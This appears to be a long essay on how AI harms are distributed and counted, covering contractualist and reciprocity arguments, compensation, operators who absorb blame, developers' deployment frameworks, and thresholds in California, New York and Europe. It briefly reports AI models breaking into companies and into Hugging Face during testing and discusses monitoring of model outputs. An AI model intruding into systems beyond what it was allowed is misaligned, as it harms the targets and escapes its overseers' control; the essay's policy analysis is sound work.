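The usual complaint about judging a risk by its outcome is that this forbids too much. Endörfer discusses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury during their life, so about ten will be injured. Losing an arm is much worse than having to take the train, so if Jeb's objection counts in full, it seems that nobody may fly.

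Judging beforehand also has strange results. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, disfiguring the people inside and reducing their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

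Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain fires at that box, each hostage's expected score is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he fires at the others, it is about 9.52. So every hostage has better prospects if you let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make it right to let one person die to spare 25 others from disfigurement, and that seems a strong objection.

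AI models often resemble the painted boxes. Suppose a model confuses two units of insulin, but only when a doctor abbreviates them in a certain way. The fault is already in the model, and the patients of doctors who write that way face a much higher risk than everyone else. Until someone looks for the fault, each patient seems to have the same small chance of a wrong dose, and the developer can tell all of them that the assistant is a good bet. Frick accepts such a gamble when finding out who is in danger would cost more than anyone could justify spending. But a 500 dollar test might identify the patients at risk here, and a developer that could find out that cheaply can't fairly rely on not knowing.

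Other contractualists have tried to avoid the choice between the two views. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections by the objective risk instead of by what people know. On one natural reading, the patients whose doctors use the abbreviation would then have a strong objection even before anyone discovered the fault. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen wants to count both the harm people eventually suffer and the risks they had to live under.

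### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this happens when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, I may put you at risk by driving past your house because you may do the same to me. You may also accept a risk from a factory you never visit if the same system brings you medicines and makes the factory's owners accept risks that benefit you.

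Hansson's proposal is more flexible than Fletcher's because it lets people exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. The clinic's patient poses no danger to the developer, but she may still gain from the assistant. Suppose her yearly chance of being given a harmful dose is 3 in 100,000 when doctors work alone and 2 in 100,000 when they use the assistant. She is safer with the assistant, although it may one day cause an error that a doctor alone wouldn't have made. If she can also claim compensation for that error, the exchange looks fair to her.

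Hansson's test requires that a risk work to the advantage of the person exposed to it, so a developer can't pass it by pointing to benefits for society. The woman whose photograph Grok turned into a bikini picture gained nothing in return. The companies that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests might eventually benefit from safer models, but that benefit is rather distant compared with the intrusion. The test is harder to apply when the evidence is poor. If a clinic has never compared its error rates with and without the assistant, neither the clinic nor its patients know whether the patients benefit on balance.

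### Whether compensation makes a risk permissible

Payment can play two parts in these arguments. It may be a condition of imposing the risk at all, so that a company acts wrongly if it releases a product without any means of paying the people it may injure. Or it may only repair the damage afterwards, so that the company does nothing wrong until it refuses to pay. If payment is a condition, a judgment-proof developer wrongs people by releasing a dangerous model without insurance, even if nobody gets hurt.

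Keating's view lies between these. He thinks an enterprise can be perfectly reasonable to impose a risk and still be unreasonable not to pay for the resulting injuries. In the *Vincent* case, the captain was right to stay at the dock, but the ship's owner still owed 500 dollars.

For contractualists who judge by the outcome, compensation can make the activity itself permissible. Endörfer argues that if Jeb receives enough to offset the loss of his arm, his objection is no longer stronger than that of the people who want to fly, so air travel can go ahead. Nozick counts compensation as full only if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the accident hadn't happened. No sum of money can do that for someone who has died, and perhaps none can for someone who has lost an arm. Endörfer maintains that judging by the outcome forbids less than its critics suppose, even when compensation isn't possible.

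Endörfer then uses compensation to argue against contractualists who judge a risk only by each person's prospects before any accident. Suppose 500,000 dollars would fully compensate Jeb. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone who gets hurt, or they could give each of the ten million people under the flight paths 50 cents now and nothing later. Both schemes cost about 5 million dollars, and before the accident both are worth 50 cents to each person, so these contractualists have no reason to prefer the first. If the airlines raised the payment to 1 dollar, they would have to prefer the second. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already had his 50 cents.

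Defenders can reply that people dislike risking their limbs, so 50 cents isn't enough. Endörfer answers that some larger payment would be, perhaps 10,000 dollars each, and Jeb would then get nothing more after losing the arm. Defenders can also say that everyone has a duty to help Jeb. But if that duty only covers a ride to the hospital, the arrangement is still callous. If it covers the full 500,000 dollars, it would also remove Jeb's objection on the rival view, so flying would be permissible there too and judging beforehand would lose its main advantage.

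Developers often defend their terms by pointing to a benefit that all users receive in advance. If the clinic's 5,000 patients share the 2,000 dollars of expected loss equally, each bears 40 cents a year. The clinic could take 40 cents off everyone's bill and say that it had paid them for the risk. The argument that free users should bear their own losses because they get a useful service for nothing works the same way. Users receive this compensation before any loss occurs, and the one who suffers the 10,000 dollar loss gets no more of it than anyone else.

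Paying people in advance for taking on risk is much less callous when they can use the money to protect themselves. The software firm that gets a 2,000 dollar discount for taking on 1,940 dollars of risk can spend the discount on insurance, if an insurer will sell it a policy at close to that price. A patient can't use 40 cents to insure herself against harm from an assistant she has never heard of.

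### People who take the blame

A nurse who approves the assistant's doses may lose her job or licence after an accident, and no indemnity between companies covers that. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names her position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

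At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not directly read the water level in an important tank, and the gauge they relied on led them to think there was too much water. They shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Two weeks later, a front-page headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

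In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people aboard died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them on other planes.

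The third case is closest to AI products. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it, was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

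All these people made mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. Police thought the Uber driver had been streaming a television programme. But Elish objects that the public and investigators looked mainly at the last person who could have prevented the accident and much less at those who designed that person's job. She cites research finding that people's attention drifts and their skills fade as machines take over more of the work, so someone watching a machine that is nearly always right is badly prepared to respond when it makes a mistake.

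This doesn't happen after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't have known, because the machine indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Operators seem most likely to be blamed unfairly when the accident is sudden and public and they had some warning that they might, in theory, have acted on.

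The nurse will usually have had such a warning, because the dose was on her screen. Suppose she approves 200 doses in a shift and one in 10,000 is wrong. She will meet an error about once in 50 shifts, after nearly 10,000 correct suggestions. Nurses' checks may still be the cheapest way to prevent injuries. But for the arrangement to be fair to the nurse, the clinic must also give her the patient's records, enough time to check each dose, and the authority to reject one without justifying herself each time. The same applies to a user whom a developer's terms make responsible for supervising an agent. If the agent works faster than the user can read, she is responsible for much that she cannot control.

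### Where the principles agree and where they part

| Who receives the risk | Consent | Reciprocity | Benefit | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who gets no compensation and doesn't know about the assistant | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair if compensation is affordable |
| A subscriber who hasn't read the terms | Fair for errors she expected | Leaves it mostly to the contract | Unfair unless all users share the loss | Depends on when one judges |
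| A nurse who has to use the assistant | Unfair unless she has other good jobs to choose from | Unfair, since she poses no similar risk to the developer | Unfair, since the companies profit more | Unfair if better working conditions are affordable |
| A software firm that knows the risk and can insure | Fair | Leaves it mostly to the contract | Fair if its share matches its profit | Probably fair |

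The patient's case is the easiest to judge because moving the risk to her is unfair under each principle for a separate reason, and a developer would have to rebut them all. She never agreed to the risk, she endangers nobody, and the companies profit more than she does. Even a contractualist who judges rules by people's prospects before any harm occurs has to take her side if compensation costs the others little. Endörfer points out that people under a flight path have better prospects under a rule with compensation than under one without it, so they can reasonably reject the rule without it. Only the 40 cent discount might avoid these objections, and it would at least require the clinic to tell patients about the risk.

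People will disagree about the software firm's case depending on how much they trust bargains. If consent is enough, the firm has no complaint, even if the developer makes most of the money. Under the benefit principle, a developer with a very large profit and a very low liability cap would be treating the firm unfairly even though the firm signed the contract. I expect most people to side with consent if the firm had other suppliers to choose from and an insurer willing to cover it, and to hesitate if it had neither. Neither answer settles whether the risk is fair to the firm's patients, because the firm can accept a risk only on its own behalf.

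The hardest cases are those in which nearly everyone gains. Suppose a health service for 10 million people uses a model to decide which callers need an ambulance, and this cuts deaths from wrong decisions from 30 a year to 20. Some of the 20 are people the old system would have saved. They didn't consent, and they pose no risk to the service in return. Frick would approve, since everyone's chance of dying has fallen from 3 in a million to 2. Judging by the outcome gives little guidance, because somebody dies under either system and contractualists don't add up deaths. Under the benefit principle, the service could go ahead, but taxpayers would have to compensate the families.

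That agreement in favour of the new system depends on who the 20 are. Suppose 6 of them come from a group of 200,000 people who speak a language the model handles badly. Each group member's chance of dying has risen from 3 to 30 in a million, even though the average risk across the whole population has fallen. Frick's argument no longer applies to the group, because the model raises each member's risk, and the exchange fails Hansson's test because it works to other people's advantage. The service could send the group's calls to human staff and keep the model for everyone else, but only if it had counted the group's deaths separately.

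## How do deployment review bodies count the people at risk?

AI developers have to decide whom to count before they release a model. A deployment review body is the committee, board or officer that approves a release, sets conditions on it or blocks it. At the largest developers, its main job is to check whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and that check does not cover a wrong dose given to a single patient.

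### Who approves a release

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders first reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that OpenAI's safety committee could halt a release even if the model was below the company's risk thresholds.

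In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds to classify its Astra model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

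Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires both the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a Risk Report every three to six months and decide on the releases that depend on it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, who elect directors and can eventually appoint a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

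Management can also stop releases before a rule requires it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, once a model reaches certain capability levels. A corporate governance body, which the framework doesn't name, decides whether the argument is good enough. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's executives can overrule it. The framework that xAI, now SpaceXSI, published in August 2025 assigns a "risk owner" to areas such as weapons and cyberattacks but doesn't describe a committee that has to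 approve releases.

None of the four frameworks reserves a seat for people the models might hurt. OpenAI has come closest to doing so for companies that hackers might attack. In December 2025, it planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, who would only advise it (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). It also has an advisory council on well-being, whose members are experts in mental health and related fields rather than users or their families.

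OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced outside assessors in November 2026 from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. These assessors can judge whether a monitoring system works. A bereaved mother probably couldn't, but she might ask why nobody was monitoring for the conversations that preceded her son's death.

### Catastrophes and capabilities

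OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so an accident that killed 900 people wouldn't qualify by its death toll. The framework tracks a danger only if it also meets four other criteria: the route to the harm is plausible, the relevant ability is measurable, frontier AI makes possible something people couldn't do with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

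Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research meet these criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 because the risks of persuasion didn't fit. The criteria suit an engineered plague much better than a chatbot that gradually makes people dependent on it, even if the chatbot affects millions.

Reviewers mostly measure what a model can do instead of estimating how many people it will hurt. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The rating triggers safeguards, and OpenAI's advisory group judges whether they reduce the risk enough. This approach is practical when nobody can estimate the probability of an attack.

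Anthropic's policy contains no casualty threshold. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new chemical and biological weapons, it compares the harm with that of COVID-19. Its other capability thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

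These documents describe possible attackers in far more detail than possible victims. Anthropic distinguishes an attacker with an undergraduate science degree from a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but it doesn't distinguish victims who are patients from those who are children, or those in countries with good hospitals from those in countries without them.

| Developer and date of framework | What it counts | Threshold | Groups it names | Harms outside the threshold |
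|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Deaths, grave injuries, money and capability levels | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Attackers, from novices to experts | Persuasion, smaller accidents, slow harms that someone can remedy |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability levels | No number | Attackers, from science graduates to well-funded teams | Smaller accidents, wrong advice, ordinary fraud |
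| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability levels | "Severe scale", with no number | Attackers, by their resources | Everyday errors and individual injuries |
| xAI, August 2025 | Deaths, money and the share of dangerous requests answered | More than 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars; under 1 in 20 requests answered | People seeking weapons or planning attacks | Sexualised images, defamation, wrong advice |

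The companies have other rules for many of the harms in the last column. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside its scaling policy, and OpenAI says its wider safety work covers harms below its threshold. But the sexualised images that Grok produced could do serious harm without causing any deaths, so they wouldn't have reached xAI's catastrophic threshold.

### What the companies say they weighed

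A framework sets the rules for a review, while risk reports and system cards (the technical documents that accompany new models) give some idea of what the reviewers considered. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models in a series of claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely".

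Readers can disagree about what such words mean. If one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and another takes it to mean 5 percent, their estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of five. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch weak arguments, but a model is hardly an independent judge of its own safety.

OpenAI's Astra shows how a capability rating can lead to action. The company's *Path to Astra* reports that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made it the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that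 the company paused about two weeks of training before release and put its largest training run on hold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a highly capable model is released. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording could fit any level of danger. The new monitoring is more specific. It samples every token the model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. But OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A review that starts from capabilities protects outsiders only if the company estimates those capabilities correctly.

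Outside the framework, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million users. The company also said it would test future models for how they handle emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. The estimate covers people at risk, not people ChatGPT harmed, but a review body could use such figures to decide which failures to look for.

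### When a rival has released a similar model

Under its framework, OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

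Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of attempts to get help with an attack, and a rival's stop 60 percent. A persistent attacker will get help from the rival anyway, so OpenAI's filters prevent few attacks while inconveniencing many honest users. OpenAI could stop only 70 percent of attempts and still be more protective than the rival.

The case is weaker if attackers can't keep trying. An attacker who makes one attempt with each company gets through at least one filter 41 percent of the time under the original rates (1 − 0.99 × 0.60), and 58 percent of the time if OpenAI relaxes its filters (1 − 0.70 × 0.60). The relaxed filters could also become the weakest available if the rival later improved its own. The clause doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards, though the condition about overall risk arguably does so implicitly.

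GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive argued that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Under Anthropic's current policy, both the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the risks that rivals already impose. The report must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if Anthropic adds little to the total. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

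Anthropic and OpenAI have a point about persistent attackers, who can choose the least protected model, but the argument doesn't apply to ordinary injuries. A patient who gets a wrong insulin dose from either company's assistant can still be harmed, even if a rival's assistant gives wrong doses too.

### Thresholds in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much lower threshold than OpenAI's framework. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An accident that killed 500 people would exceed this threshold but not OpenAI's.

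The incident must also be one of the kinds the law covers: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model escaping human control, or unsupervised conduct that is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder, assault or theft if a person did it. Suppose a faulty update makes the clinic assistant give 60 patients wrong insulin doses in one morning. That is more than 50 serious injuries, but it probably isn't any of these kinds of incident.

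California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but doesn't forbid them to release a model whose risks they judge to be catastrophic. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and adopted a definition of catastrophic risk like California's. The act takes effect in January 2027.

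The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has no casualty threshold. Under the code, developers should assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and look for other systemic risks. Each developer defines its own tiers of risk and decides what level is acceptable. The code is broader than California's law because the systemic risks it covers can include harm to fundamental rights, but it leaves more to the developer's judgement.

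The developers therefore keep separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers harmful manipulation, a year after dropping persuasion from its main framework. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also covers manipulation and cyberattacks, though the company's scaling policy has no separate threshold for either. Regulation seems to have widened the range of risks these companies assess, but it hasn't made them use the same categories when they decide on catastrophic risk.

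The laws give more weight to harm to individuals after an accident. Under the European code, a developer generally has ten days to report its model's involvement in a person's death. In California, a single injury can be a reportable incident if it results from stolen model weights or a loss of control. One death can therefore require a report, even though the advance assessment focuses on harm to more than 50 people.

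### Other ways to count

The simplest alternative is expected deaths, which a reviewer calculates by adding up everyone's probability of dying. A 1 percent risk to one person and a 0.1 percent risk to each of ten people both come to 0.01 expected deaths. This measure treats every life equally and includes small accidents as well as catastrophes, but it doesn't reflect how concentrated the risk is.

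Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, also limits how much risk any one person should bear. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests a maximum yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. If the risk is below about 1 in a million, HSE usually asks for no further reduction. Between these levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth.

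Limits on each person's risk can miss a rare accident that kills many people at once. Engineers therefore draw F–N curves, with the number of deaths, *N*, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill at least that many people on the vertical axis. A regulator can draw a downward-sloping line on the graph and reject any installation whose curve rises above it.

HSE's guidance sets one point on such a graph. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A Dutch guideline for industrial sites is stricter about large accidents, requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. HSE and California both chose a figure around 50, but HSE gives a frequency, while California's law refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk.

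American research-ethics boards give outsiders a formal role. A board needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. If it reviews a study on prisoners, one member must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. The board asks whether the researchers have minimised the risks, whether the benefits justify those risks and whether participants are selected fairly. A university can reject a study that the board approved, but it can't approve one that the board rejected. By contrast, OpenAI's management can go ahead with a deployment against its advisory group's recommendation.

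Research-ethics boards would solve only part of the problem. They normally require participants' consent, which a developer can't get from every bystander. Under American rules, they are also not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results, so they protect participants better than the public. Their approach would suit a trial at two clinics better than a general release.

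### Two ways to reach ten expected deaths

Suppose one AI system controls heavy machinery near 1,000 bystanders, and each has a 1 percent chance of dying in a year. Another system advises 100 million users, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance. Both cause 10 expected deaths a year:

- Bystanders: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- Users: 100,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 10

If each death happens in a separate accident, neither system meets a threshold of more than 50 deaths per incident. Adding up the deaths over the year wouldn't help, because if the risks are independent, the total would usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of more than 50 would be less than one in a billion billion.

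Only the machinery exceeds HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, because each bystander's risk is 100 times the limit and each user's is a thousandth of it. The result changes again if the bystanders' deaths all happen together. Suppose the machinery has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an explosion that kills all 1,000 bystanders. Expected deaths and individual risks stay the same, but the explosion would kill well over the threshold of 50 people and is 50 times as likely as HSE would tolerate.

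| | Bystanders, separate accidents | Bystanders, one explosion | Users, separate accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| More than 50 deaths in one incident | No | Yes | No |
| Individual limit of 1 in 10,000 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| HSE limit for accidents that kill 50 or more | Passes | Fails | Passes |

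If these are the only facts, it seems right to reject the machinery but not the advice. Nobody should face a 1 percent yearly risk of death because of where she happens to work or live, and contractualists who judge each person's prospects separately would agree. The users face a tiny risk and get advice in return.

But an individual limit alone doesn't cap total deaths. If the advice system expanded to a billion users, 100 of them would die each year and the system would still pass. An average can also hide a higher risk to a vulnerable group. If all ten deaths occurred among 20,000 teenagers in crisis, their risk would be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

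A review body could combine the methods by using the individual limit to reject a system that is too dangerous for any one group, and expected deaths to decide how much more to spend on safeguards for a system that passes. Suppose a 50 million dollar safeguard would halve the users' deaths for a year, saving five lives. It would cost 10 million dollars per life saved, which is less than the roughly 13 million dollars the US Department of Transportation uses to value preventing a death.

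### A public risk statement

Companies that sell shares already have to describe risks to investors. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else. He bases the idea on a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with Oxfam. The register records how severe each risk is, who bore the harm and whether a remedy is ready.

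Its entries include harms that would not meet any catastrophe threshold. An algorithm wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands for fraud, a Polish doctor's skills eroded through reliance on software, and Kenyan workers had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. Chakravorti found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of skills. In his statement, a developer would report who checks the AI's work, such as the nurse who approves the clinic assistant's doses, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

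The register is more useful for finding neglected harms than for measuring them. It draws on investigations, court cases, technical reports and the press, so it probably misses harms in places with few journalists or lawyers. It also cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm without the number of people who used each system. Developers could supply that information in their statements, for example by reporting serious injuries per million users and how much compensation they had paid.

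Anthropic's duty to the people it materially affects gives Chakravorti's proposal some support. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has promoted those people's interests and its public benefit, but doesn't normally require an outside audit. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The proposal could also apply to OpenAI, whose business is a public benefit corporation too.

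### Why developers set high thresholds

OpenAI says its high threshold gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, which is a good reason for it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a plague that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, ten times as many as in the advice example. Reviewers who spent all their time on common complaints might miss that risk. The threshold is also easier to defend when courts, medical regulators and product teams deal with smaller harms, although many injured people receive nothing from any of them.

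Small risks are hard to measure before release. If testers observe *n* people for a year and none dies, they can be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk of death is below about 3/*n*. They would need only 300 people to rule out a 1 percent risk, but 30 million to rule out a risk of 1 in 10 million. The deaths would also be hard to detect after release. At American death rates, roughly 900,000 of 100 million people would die in an ordinary year. A risk of 1 in 10 million would add ten deaths, too few to distinguish from normal variation.

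Reviewers could count dangerous answers instead of deaths. Suppose one in 1,000 dangerous answers leads to a death. A user's 1 in 10 million chance of dying then corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a dangerous answer. Testers could look for a risk of that size by simulating a year's use by 30,000 people. They would still need evidence of how often dangerous answers lead to deaths and how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

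Counting groups separately would require more personal data. A developer can't find out whether its model fails speakers of one language more often without recording users' languages, and checking for harm to children or patients requires more sensitive information. Close monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's new system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Constantin. If every smaller harm needed a similar system, developers might raise prices or delay useful models.

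Developers also have a legal reason to avoid precise estimates. In 1973, Ford gave the US car-safety regulator a calculation about fuel leaks in rollovers. Ford estimated that changes costing $11 a vehicle would prevent 180 burn deaths, but that they would cost $137 million in total and bring only $49.5 million in benefits. The calculation covered vehicles across the industry, but it became notorious in the scandal over fires in Ford's Pinto. If an AI developer wrote in a memo that it expected ten users to die each year, the memo could do similar damage to the developer. But without such an estimate, the developer can't tell which of two safeguards would save more people.
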